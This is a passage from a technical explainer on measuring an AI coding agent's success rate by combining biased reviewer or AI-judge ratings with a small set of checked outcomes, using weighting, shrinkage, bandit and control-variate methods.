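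Other people scored the overall quality of the same texts, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This is weaker evidence of bias, because better answers may also sound more confident. Most evidence about length has the same problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, includes human comparisons in which Hindi speakers picked the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time, but longer answers may well be more relevant. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes closer to isolating a bias, because its evaluators were more satisfied with answers that had more depth and references even when the answers' credibility was doubtful.

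AI judges can favor formatting and flattery more strongly than people do. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI evaluators preferred flattering answers roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI judge should therefore measure the bias again.

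Long rating jobs can add noise. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of Setswana tweets in seven batches of 500. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention.

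Fatigue may not be the main cause, however. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. The later batches also stretched over more days, around the time of university deadlines. Inattention could also create bias if tired reviewers approve by default. The company should draw its pairs from the whole reviewing period rather than from a single morning when reviewers were alert.

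### Bias that ratings alone can't reveal

Without outcomes, the company can't work out its reviewers' bias from the approval rate. A rate of 0.70 could come from perfect reviewers and a 70% repair success rate, from the reviewers in the example and a 60% success rate, or from reviewers who approve every success and 40% of failures and a 50% success rate. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help the company tell which explanation is correct.

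Comparisons have the same problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a common way to correct AI judges that favor long answers. It assumes that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b with probability

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ is an answer's true quality. The value of x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first.

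Comparisons alone can't separate an elaborate answer's quality from the bias in its favor, c, because adding δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a polished repair beats a plain one by one unit, it could be better by one unit with no bias, equally good with a bias of one, or worse by one unit with a bias of two. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of answers, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. The argument doesn't depend on the judge being a machine, so it also applies to human comparisons. Order bias is easier to measure, since an experimenter can show the same pair in both orders.

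Programs meant to remove length bias produce a corrected score by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. They treat any increase in apparent quality with length as bias. If longer answers really are better, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores.

Xu and colleagues found cases of both kinds:

- **SummEval**, a set of machine-written summaries that people scored for quality. Longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43.
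- **Nectar**, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each. The share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The AI model GPT-4 supplied the reference ranking and itself rewards detail, so this is weaker evidence that the longer answers were better.
- **LLMBar**, which includes pairs whose worse answer looks more appealing. In one subset, the judge preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although it was the better one in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the right answers from 0.58 to 0.86. The researchers used right answers to fit this correction, however, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found it from comparisons alone.

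In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. The company can't compute that correlation without knowing the true quality of some repairs.

The company can, however, test a correction on a few trusted answers. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But the trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the rule could still make this mistake on as many as 6% of sets. Even where the judge's preference for elaboration was misleading, the rule applied the correction only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40. The company would probably need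 more repair outcomes than that, because each one is a noisier measure of quality than a trusted comparison.

A better option is to show reviewers the same content in two forms. Xu and colleagues compared terse and elaborate versions of the same answers, so true quality canceled out and they could estimate c. The company could take 400 patches, write a plain and a polished description of each, and give the two versions to different reviewers. Because the code is identical, any systematic difference in approval comes from the description. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03 and would require no ground-truth checks or month-long wait.

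This measures only the effect of the description. It can't show whether reviewers are too generous overall or whether they favor a certain style of code, since changing the code may change whether the repair works. The company has to wait for outcomes to measure those biases.

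## Choosing how much weight to give a biased estimate

Even without a precise measure of its reviewers' bias, the company can average its two estimates of the agent's success rate. Let θ̂_u be the unbiased estimate from the outcomes and θ̂_b the biased one from the ratings. If λ is the weight on the ratings, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\hat\theta_b + (1-\lambda)\hat\theta_u$$

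With λ = 0 the company uses only its outcomes, and with λ = 1 only its ratings.

### Deriving the best weight

The error of the combined estimate is λ times the error of the ratings plus (1 − λ) times the error of the outcomes. Squaring this sum and averaging over repetitions gives

$$\text{MSE}(\lambda) = \lambda^2(\mu^2+\sigma_b^2) + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_u^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\sigma_{bu}$$

where μ is the bias of the ratings, σ_b² is the variance of the rating average, and σ_u² is the variance of the outcome average. The covariance, σ_bu, is positive if the two averages tend to come out too high in the same samples. The bias doesn't appear in the last term because the outcomes' errors average zero, and multiplying them by a constant leaves that average at zero.

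Plotted against λ, the MSE is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which is at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_u^2-\sigma_{bu}}{(\mu^2+\sigma_b^2)+\sigma_u^2-2\sigma_{bu}}$$

The denominator is the average squared difference between the two estimates. For independent samples, the best weight on the ratings rises as the outcomes get noisier and falls as the ratings get noisier or more biased. Oberst and colleagues give this proof and describe the result as generally known. They trace such weighted averages to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on forecasting.

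In reinforcement learning, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) applies the formula to a value model, which predicts how much reward an agent will earn. It averages this prediction with the results of a few actual attempts. The prediction is the biased estimate, which takes little compute to produce, and the attempts provide the noisy, unbiased one.

### What the weight does in the example

If the 50 outcomes and 2,000 ratings come from independent samples, the covariance is zero and

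$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.0048}{(0.0100+0.0001)+0.0048} = 0.32$$

The MSE falls from 0.0048 with outcomes alone to 0.0033. If the 50 checked repairs are among the 2,000 rated ones, the covariance is only about 0.00006, and the weight is still 0.32.

A common mistake is to weight the two estimates by their variances and leave out the bias. The ratings would then get 0.0048/0.0049, or 98% of the weight, and the MSE would be 0.0097, about twice what the company would get from the outcomes alone.

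| Outcomes | Best weight on ratings | MSE, outcomes alone | MSE, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.0120 | 0.0055 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.00048 | 0.00046 |

The right weight for the ratings shrinks as outcomes accumulate, because the variance of the outcome-based estimate falls while the bias of the ratings stays the same. A company that kept its initial weight of 0.32 would have an MSE of about 0.0013 at 500 outcomes, nearly three times the MSE from using the outcomes alone.

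At the best weight, the 2,000 ratings are worth about 24 extra outcomes, however many outcomes the company already has. Even an unlimited number of ratings would be worth only about 24. If the company could halve its reviewers' bias to 0.05, perhaps with better instructions, the same 2,000 ratings would be worth about 92 outcomes. Reducing the bias is therefore a much better use of money than collecting more ratings.

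*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) proves that combining the estimates always helps when the bias and variances are known, however large the bias. But a company that knew its reviewers' exact bias would just subtract it and get an MSE of about 0.0001. The weight λ* makes more sense for a company that knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, model this situation by treating the bias as a random draw with mean zero and variance γ². Their weights on the two estimates have the same form, with γ² in place of μ².

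The weight doesn't have to be exact. For independent samples, any weight between 0 and 2λ*, which is about 0.64 here, gives a lower MSE than the outcomes alone. But underestimating the bias is riskier than overestimating it. If the company assumes a bias of 0.05 when the true bias is 0.10, it gives the ratings 65% of the weight and loses the whole benefit. If it assumes 0.20, it gives them 11% and still lowers the MSE to 0.0039.

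A correct upper limit on the bias is therefore enough to guarantee an improvement. The company can use the limit in place of μ in the formula, and the resulting weight will never exceed λ*. If the limit is too low, though, the company can do worse than if it had ignored the biased estimate. A company that assumes a bias of at most 0.10 does worse once the true bias passes about 0.16, and its MSE grows without bound as the bias increases.

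### Estimating the weight when the bias is unknown

If the company has no limit it trusts, it can estimate the weight from the data. Oberst and colleagues use a plug-in rule, which replaces each unknown in the formula with an estimate. If d is the difference between the two averages, d² stands in for μ²:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\hat\sigma_u^2-\hat\sigma_{bu}}{(d^2+\hat\sigma_b^2)+\hat\sigma_u^2-2\hat\sigma_{bu}}$$

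However, this difference is about as noisy as the outcome average itself. As a result, the rule gives the most weight to the ratings when they confirm an error in the outcome average and the least when they could correct one. Suppose the approval rate is 0.70 and the true success rate is 0.60, as before. If 50 outcomes average 0.60, the ratings get 32% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.63. If the outcomes average 0.70, the two sources agree, so the ratings get 98% of the weight and the estimate stays at 0.70. If the outcomes average 0.50, the ratings could pull the estimate back up toward the true rate, but they get only 11% of the weight and the estimate is 0.52.

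Whether combining the estimates helps depends on the size of the bias. Oberst and colleagues show this with a performance curve, which plots the MSE of the combined estimate, divided by the MSE of the unbiased estimate alone, against the true bias. The curve starts below 1 because a small bias does little harm and the extra data reduce the noise. It crosses 1 at the bias threshold, where combining starts to hurt. It peaks at a moderate bias, which is large enough to distort the estimate but too small to detect reliably. When the bias is large, the two estimates clearly differ, so the weight on the biased one drops to almost zero and the curve returns to 1.

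In their main example, each estimate is the average of n = 1,000 independent observations with a variance of 1. The curve crosses 1 at a bias of about 0.06, or roughly 2/√n, and most of the rules they tested do worst when the bias is between 3/√n and 5/√n. More generally, for independent estimates, the curve crosses 1 when the squared bias, μ², is about twice the variance of the difference between the estimates.

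For the repair company, the threshold is √(2 × 0.0049), or 0.099, almost exactly equal to its reviewers' bias of 0.10. The best weight would cut the MSE by a third, but the plug-in rule would not reduce it on average.

Oberst and colleagues prove that when the estimates are independent and their variances are known, the plug-in rule's MSE is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate alone, whatever the bias. To derive this bound, they suppose that an adversary sees the outcome average and then places the biased estimate where it does the most damage, one standard error of the difference away from that average. Real reviewers don't choose their bias after seeing the outcomes, so typical losses are smaller. In Oberst and colleagues' simulations, the MSE never rose by more than 27%.

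Collecting more outcomes doesn't steadily improve the plug-in rule relative to using the outcomes alone. With 500 outcomes, the threshold drops to 0.034, well below the reviewers' bias of 0.10, and the rule's MSE would be about 0.00055, against 0.00048 for the outcomes alone. With 5,000, the rule's MSE would be only about 1% higher than that of the outcomes alone, because the rule would give the ratings almost no weight. The company would do best to stop averaging in the raw ratings once it has a few hundred outcomes.

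### Testing and thresholding

Many analysts would first test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If the difference isn't significant, they pool the data, weighting by variance alone. Otherwise they use only the unbiased estimate. This method, called test-then-pool, can easily miss a bias that matters. With 50 outcomes and the usual 5% significance level, the company's test would miss a bias of 0.10 about 70% of the time, and each time the ratings would get 98% of the weight.

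Soft thresholding avoids the sudden switch. It moves the unbiased estimate toward the pooled one by at most a set number of standard errors. If the two are closer than that, it uses the pooled estimate.

The table compares the rules' MSEs for the company, treating both averages as normally distributed and holding their variances fixed. Soft thresholding uses a limit of one standard error, about 0.07. Using the 50 outcomes alone gives an MSE of 0.0048 in every row.

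| Bias of ratings | Best weight, bias known | Plug-in rule | Test-then-pool | Soft thresholding | Variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.0048 | 0.0091 | 0.0054 | 0.0097 |
| 0.15 | 0.0040 | 0.0058 | 0.0117 | 0.0080 | 0.0216 |
| 0.20 | 0.0043 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.0384 |
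| 0.30 | 0.0046 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | 0.0095 | 0.0863 |

Soft thresholding is the best of the practical rules if the company expects a bias of about 0.05 or less. But it always moves the estimate toward the ratings, even when they are obviously wrong, so as the bias grows, its MSE levels off at about twice that of using the outcomes alone. Test-then-pool does much worse at moderate biases, though its MSE falls again at large ones. The plug-in rule gains the least when the ratings are good, but its worst loss is the smallest.

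Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, reach a similar conclusion about testing. They compare each rule with an oracle, an imaginary statistician who knows the size of the bias and combines the estimates accordingly. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case percentage gap between its MSE and the oracle's, across all levels of bias. In one of their examples, a precise but possibly biased method estimates the effect of an extra newspaper on voter turnout at 0.26 percentage points, and a noisier, unbiased method estimates it at 0.43. The difference isn't statistically significant, so test-then-pool would report 0.26. Soft thresholding with their recommended limit of 0.64 standard errors gives about 0.36. In that setting, soft thresholding's MSE is never more than 46% above the oracle's, while test-then-pool's can be 118% above it.

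Lin (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, also recommends soft thresholding, because it has a lower worst-case risk than test-then-pool or variance weighting. Oberst and colleagues are less favorable. In their simulations, soft thresholding always had a better best case but a worse worst case than the plug-in rule. The choice of limit probably explains much of the disagreement. Oberst and colleagues used a default limit of about 1.3 standard errors with 1,000 observations, roughly double the limit that Armstrong and colleagues chose for their example. A larger limit means a bigger permanent penalty. The performance of test-then-pool also depends on its settings. In one simulation, a version that adjusted its significance level to the estimated bias had about the same worst case as the plug-in rule.

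Whichever rule the company picks, it can also follow Lin's other suggestion and report how its conclusion changes as the assumed bias grows, rather than commit to one guess about the bias. The b-value is the assumed bias at which the combined result stops being statistically significant. A simple version uses the ratings alone. Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent succeeds more than half the time. Fifty outcomes are too few to tell, because their 95% interval includes 0.50. The approval rate is at least 0.68 after allowing for noise, so the ratings support a success rate above 0.50 unless they are too high by more than 0.18. The company can then discuss whether a bias of 0.18 is plausible, which is easier than discussing what weight to use.

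### Shrinking many estimates at once

So far the company has estimated one number. If it estimates success rates for many types of bug, it can use all of them together to learn how far ratings typically are from outcomes. Green and Strawderman proposed a rule for this in 1991. For K quantities, each with an unbiased estimate of variance σ², it gives the biased estimates a common weight of

$$\lambda_{GS} = \frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat\theta_{b,k}-\hat\theta_{u,k})^2}$$

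and caps the weight at 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the noisy estimates toward the steadier ones. With at least three quantities and normally distributed outcome averages, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the unbiased estimates alone, whatever the biases are.

Suppose the company has ten types of bug, with 50 outcomes and 2,000 ratings for each, and the reviewers are 0.10 too generous on all of them. In a typical sample the weight is about 0.26, and the total error is roughly 23% lower than with outcomes alone. With a single type and the same bias, the plug-in rule only matched the error from outcomes alone. It does better with ten types because ten squared differences give a much steadier estimate of the typical bias than one does.

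The guarantee applies only to the total error, and the estimates for individual types can get much worse. Suppose instead that the reviewers are unbiased on nine types and 0.30 too generous on the tenth. The total error still falls by about 25%, and the MSE for each of the nine types falls to about 0.0025, but the MSE for the tenth nearly triples, from 0.0048 to about 0.013. If the tenth type is security bugs, the company may not want to accept a worse estimate there in exchange for better estimates elsewhere.

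Green and Strawderman assumed that every unbiased estimate is equally noisy. In *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to estimates that differ in variance and importance. They prove that one version has lower total error than the unbiased estimates if no single quantity accounts for more than a quarter of the total variance, weighted by importance. The company can check this before it looks at any ratings. If one of its ten types had only 10 outcomes and the rest had 50, that type would account for about 36% of the variance and the guarantee would not apply.

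The cap on the weight also matters. When Oberst and colleagues applied this rule to a single quantity without a cap, it never beat the unbiased estimate in their example, because the weight becomes very large whenever the two estimates happen to be close. In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) take a further precaution with machine predictions by correcting the bias within each problem before shrinking their estimates toward the predictions.

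Lower total error also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman and Hunter, 2026) distinguishes between experiments that measure every effect accurately and experiments that find the best option. A company choosing the color of a search bar, for example, only needs to know which color earns more. Shrinkage helps with accurate measurement, but it can lead to worse choices when the ratings are more biased for some options than for others. In the earlier example, plain repairs succeeded 65% of the time and polished ones 55%, but reviewers overrated the polished ones by 0.20. Giving those ratings a common weight of 0.32 shrinks the expected advantage of plain repairs from 0.10 to 0.036, and any weight above 0.50 puts polished repairs ahead.

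### Why no rule wins at every bias

Each rule for a single quantity does worse than the outcomes alone at some level of bias, and a cleverer rule wouldn't fix this. Suppose the outcomes and the ratings both average 0.70. The true success rate may be 0.70 and the reviewers unbiased. Or the true rate may be 0.60, with the reviewers 0.10 too generous and the 50 outcomes about 1.4 standard errors too high by chance. The company has the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer. To improve on the outcomes alone when the reviewers are unbiased, a rule has to give the ratings weight when the two averages are close, which makes it do worse in some cases where they are close only by chance.

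Oberst and colleagues formalize the argument by replacing the biased estimate with an arbitrary constant, such as 0.37, chosen without looking at any repairs. If some rule could combine 0.37 with the outcomes and beat the outcome average for every possible bias, it would do so using a number that carries no information about the repairs. Stein showed in 1956 that this is impossible for normally distributed data, because no estimate of a single mean has a lower MSE than the sample average at every true value.

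Stein's result has an exception for three or more means judged by their total error, which makes Green and Strawderman's guarantee possible. But the guarantee doesn't extend to any particular mean. For a single quantity, the company needs information from outside the two averages, such as a believable limit on the bias.

### Choosing actions with biased data

The company may also want to use ratings to choose between repair strategies. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward only for the option it picked. The learner's regret is the total reward it lost by not always picking the best option.

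A well-known policy called UCB (upper confidence bound) computes an optimistic value for each option by adding a margin for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest value. Options with few trials have wide margins, so the policy keeps trying them until there is good evidence that they are worse.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, ask whether a learner can do better by using past data that may be biased, such as American sales figures for a product about to launch in Singapore. Ideally, the learner would need fewer trials when the past data are accurate and do no worse than UCB when they aren't. Cheung and Lyu prove that no policy can do both without some limit on the bias.

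A company that relies on past data saves trials by rarely trying the option that looks worse, but it may then have too few trials to learn that the past data were wrong. Suppose reviewers prefer polished repairs, so the company uses the plain strategy for only 10 of its next 1,000 repairs. If plain repairs actually succeed 10 percentage points more often, the company would lose about 99 successful repairs by using the polished strategy for the other 990. It probably wouldn't discover this, because a success rate estimated from ten outcomes has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

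The proof compares two worlds with identical past data and T rounds of choices. In both, option 1 has an average reward of 0.

1. In the first world the past data are accurate, and option 2 is worse by T^(−β), where β is between 0 and ½. Suppose a policy beats UCB here by keeping its regret below C·T^(β−ε)·log T, where C and ε are positive constants.
2. Each try of option 2 costs T^(−β), so on average the policy can try it at most N = C·T^(2β−ε)·log T times.
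3. In the second world, option 2's true average is higher by 1/√N, which makes it the better option. But 1/√N is exactly one standard error for an average of N rewards with a variance of 1, so the policy can't reliably tell the two worlds apart.
4. It therefore often keeps choosing option 1 in the second world, and its regret grows at least as fast as T^(1−β). This is faster than √T, which is roughly UCB's worst case.

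The result holds even with unlimited past data. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) similarly proves that a seller who sets prices without knowing the bias in the past data can't get a better worst-case guarantee than one who learns from scratch.

Cheung and Lyu's own policy, MIN-UCB, asks the user for the missing information. For each option, the user states a limit V on the difference between the past average and the true one. The policy then computes two optimistic values. One uses only the n new outcomes, as in UCB. The other pools them with the m past observations and adds a penalty for the possible bias:

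$$\frac{n\bar Y+m\bar X}{n+m} + \sqrt{\frac{L}{n+m}} + \frac{m}{n+m}V$$

where Ȳ and X̄ are the new and past averages and L is a term that grows slowly with time. If V is correct, both values are very likely to be at or above the option's true average, so MIN-UCB can safely use the smaller one.

For example, suppose a repair strategy has succeeded in 21 of 50 tries, and reviewers approved 45% of 2,000 earlier repairs that used it. With a simple margin of two standard errors, the optimistic value from outcomes alone is 0.56. If the reviewers' bias is at most 0.05, the pooled value is 0.52, so MIN-UCB uses 0.52 and the company can drop the strategy sooner. If the bias could be as large as 0.20, the pooled value is 0.67, so MIN-UCB uses 0.56 and the ratings make no difference.

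The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. In Cheung and Lyu's analysis, past data on an inferior option reduce regret only if

$$V + (\text{past average} - \text{true average}) < \Delta$$

where Δ is how much worse the option is than the best one. Ratings that are too low for a bad option help, because the learner abandons it earlier. Generous reviewers are more of a problem. With a bias of +0.10 and a perfectly accurate limit of 0.10, the left side is 0.20, so the guarantee gives no saving on strategies less than 20 percentage points behind the best. This is true even if the reviewers are equally generous to every strategy, which wouldn't change the ranking at all. MIN-UCB limits the bias on each option separately and takes no advantage of an offset they share.

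In simulations with four options, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and matched UCB when V was large. Policies that always used the past data were less reliable. But the company still has to set V, and Cheung and Lyu's theorem means it can't tune V during the trials and still hope to beat UCB. Based on the paired sample of 50 repairs, a defensible V would be 0.23, the top of the 95% interval for the bias, but 0.23 is too large to help with most comparisons.

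Sometimes the company cares more about picking the right strategy at the end than about losses along the way. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, study how many new trials it takes to identify the best option with a chosen level of confidence. They too find that, without a limit on the bias, any method that saves trials when the past data are helpful needs more trials than an ordinary method in some case where the past data are misleading.

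Their method, LUCB-H, also takes a limit V for each option. It computes pessimistic values as well as optimistic ones, with and without the past data, and uses the tighter of each. It keeps testing the two leading options until the leader's pessimistic value is at least as high as the runner-up's optimistic value. Past data on an inferior option are guaranteed to save trials only if V plus the signed bias is below a quarter of Δ, which is a stricter condition than MIN-UCB's. For reviewers with a bias of +0.10 and a V of 0.10, the option would have to be more than 80 percentage points worse than the best.

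In simulations, the number of trials LUCB-H saved depended on the pattern of bias. One setup had five options, with true averages of 0.8 for the best and 0.4 for the rest. When the past data exaggerated this gap, putting the best at 0.9 and the others at 0.2, LUCB-H needed far fewer trials than the ordinary method, even though every past average was wrong. When the past data reversed the order, putting the best at 0.4 and the others at 0.6, LUCB-H needed about as many trials as the ordinary method. When only some of the inferior options had helpful past data, it saved trials on those and tested the rest as usual.

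These impossibility results apply when the biased data arrive as a separate batch before the trials start. The company's reviewers, however, also rate the new repairs whose outcomes it later learns. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) studies a learner that receives both a biased signal and the true reward for the same trial. Its method improves on UCB however large the bias is, and it needs no stated limit on the bias. The method uses the correlation between the two signals, so the average level of the biased signal does not matter.

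## Using human ratings to reduce noise without adding bias

Every rule in the last section reduced noise by letting some of the reviewers' bias into the estimate. The company can reduce noise without adding bias because reviewers also rated the 50 repairs that it checked. Their ratings of those 50 suggest whether the sample was better or worse than usual, and the company can adjust the estimate to account for that.

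### Adjusting for an unlucky sample

Suppose 26 of the 50 checked repairs succeed, a rate of 0.52. Reviewers had approved 31 of the 50, a rate of 0.62, compared with 0.70 for all 2,000 repairs. The sample probably contains a larger share of weak repairs than the full set, so 0.52 is probably too low. The company multiplies the difference in approval rates, 0.08, by a coefficient of 0.54 and adds the result to 0.52. This raises the estimate to 0.56, closer to the true rate of 0.60.

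In general, if the company checks n repairs and has ratings alone for N more, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar R_{\text{all}} - \bar R_n)$$

where Ȳ_n is the average outcome of the checked repairs, R̄_n is their average rating, and R̄_all is the average rating of all n + N repairs. The difference in brackets is a control variate, a correction that averages zero but is correlated with the noise in the estimate.

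To see why the correction averages zero, let μ be the reviewers' bias. A repair picked at random has an expected rating of θ + μ, which is 0.70 in the example. If the company picks the checked repairs at random, both rating averages have this expected value, so for any fixed λ

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = \theta + \lambda\,[(\theta+\mu)-(\theta+\mu)] = \theta$$

The size of the bias makes no difference, because more generous reviewers would raise both averages by the same expected amount. A bias gap cancels too, because a random sample has, on average, the same share of polished repairs as the full set.

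The correction reduces the error on average if the company chooses λ well, but it can make a particular estimate worse. For example, if 33 of the 50 repairs had succeeded and reviewers had approved the same 31, the correction would have moved the estimate from 0.66 to 0.70.

The formula is closely related to the weighted average in the last section. Rearranging it gives

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,[\bar R_{\text{all}} - (\bar R_n-\bar Y_n)] + (1-\lambda)\,\bar Y_n$$

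The term R̄_n − Ȳ_n is the bias measured on the paired sample. The company still averages the same two sources, but it first subtracts this bias from the approval rate. The earlier proof that no rule wins at every bias applied to rules that use only two averages. Here the company has a third, the average rating of the checked repairs.

### When the correction stays unbiased

The checked repairs must be a random sample of the rated ones. Suppose the company instead uses the earlier customer reports, which overrepresent failures and give a success rate of 0.43. Reviewers approved about 62% of the reported repairs, so the correction raises the estimate only to 0.47, still far below 0.60.

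Lee and colleagues show that such corrections can be biased when the checked and rated cases come from different populations. They recommend the error-rate formula instead, which is valid if the two error rates are the same in both populations. In the customer example, the reports still show reviewers approving 89% of successes and 42% of failures, so the formula gives the correct success rate, (0.70 − 0.42)/(0.89 − 0.42) ≈ 0.60. But if the company had to estimate the error rates from 50 randomly checked repairs, the formula's variance would be about 0.015, three times that of the outcomes alone.

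Old ratings can cause the same problem. If the 1,950 extra ratings came from an earlier version of the agent with an approval rate of 60%, the correction would average about −0.05 instead of zero.

The proof also assumes that λ is fixed in advance. In practice the company usually has to estimate λ from the same 50 pairs. Errors in λ can then be correlated with errors in the rating averages, so their product may not average zero, which would bias the estimate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked pairs, and the standard error in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as many checked pairs, the bias would be about a hundredth as large and the standard error about a tenth.

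For yes-or-no ratings, fitting λ adds no bias at all. The fitted value is the success rate of the approved repairs in the sample minus that of the rejected ones, and the whole estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\theta = \bar R_{\text{all}}\,\hat s_{\text{approved}} + (1-\bar R_{\text{all}})\,\hat s_{\text{rejected}}$$

where ŝ is the success rate among checked repairs of each kind. The company can calculate this without mentioning control variates. It finds how often approved and rejected repairs succeed, then weights the two rates by how common each rating is among all 2,000 repairs. It only needs at least one repair of each kind in the sample. Ratings on a ten-point scale offer no such guarantee, but the company could take λ from an earlier batch, or fit it on half the pairs and apply it to the other half.

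### The best coefficient

The correction can be rewritten as N/(n+N) times the difference between the average ratings of the unchecked and checked repairs. These are separate random samples, so for one repair with rating variance σ_R², outcome variance σ_Y² and covariance σ_RY between the two, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_Y^2 - \frac{N}{n+N}\left(2\lambda\sigma_{RY} - \lambda^2\sigma_R^2\right)\right]$$

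The term in round brackets is largest when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_{RY}}{\sigma_R^2} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_R}$$

where ρ is the correlation between ratings and outcomes. Substituting this value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

In the example, λ* is 0.5 × 0.490/0.458, or about 0.54, which is also the difference between the success rates of approved repairs (76%) and rejected repairs (22%). With 50 checked repairs and 1,950 others, the variance factor is 1 − 0.25 × 1,950/2,000 = 0.756, so the variance falls by about 24%, from 0.0048 to 0.0036. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 66 checks without ratings. Estimating λ from the pairs raises the variance only slightly, to about 0.0037.

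The table compares this with two ways of blending in the raw ratings, assuming the correlation stays at 0.5 as the bias changes. Using the outcomes alone gives an MSE of 0.0048.

| Bias of ratings | Best blend, bias known | Plug-in blend, bias unknown | Control variate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0036 |
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 |
| 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.0048 | 0.0036 |
| 0.20 | 0.0043 | 0.0060 | 0.0036 |

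At the reviewers' actual bias of 0.10, the control variate does nearly as well as the best blend and doesn't require knowing the bias, while the plug-in rule brings no improvement. Above a bias of about 0.12, the control variate beats the best blend. Blending is better when the ratings are nearly unbiased, but 50 outcomes are too few for the company to tell whether they are.

The control variate's advantage grows with the number of checks. Blending in the raw ratings never helps more than about 24 extra outcomes would. If the company checked 500 of the 2,000 repairs, the control variate would help as much as about 115 extra outcomes, and its MSE would be 0.00039, compared with 0.00046 for the best blend.

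### The variance floor

Collecting more ratings soon stops helping. As N grows, N/(n+N) approaches 1 and the variance approaches

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

This is the variance floor, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 75% of the variance of the checks alone. The company is already close to it. With its current ratings, its 50 checks give as precise an estimate as 66.1 checks alone, and unlimited ratings would raise that only to 66.7.

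Even if reviewers rated every repair, the company would know exactly how many they approve, but it would still have to learn from 50 outcomes how often approved and rejected repairs each succeed.

Chaganty and colleagues prove that, given the variances and the correlation, no unbiased estimator that uses the same two signals has a lower worst-case variance than this formula. To reduce the variance further, the company can check more repairs, find ratings that predict outcomes better, or accept some bias.

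The largest share of checks that ratings can save is the square of their correlation with true outcomes, so each equal increase in correlation saves more than the last. A correlation of 0.3 saves at most 9% of the checks, 0.5 at most 25%, and 0.7 at most 49%. At 0.80, the highest correlation possible given the company's approval and success rates, 50 checks with ratings could be as precise as about 140 without them.

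### Prediction-powered inference and doubly robust estimation

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine-learning predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and the team applied it to data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and census analysis. To estimate an average, the original method takes the average prediction on the unlabeled data and subtracts the average prediction error on the labeled data.

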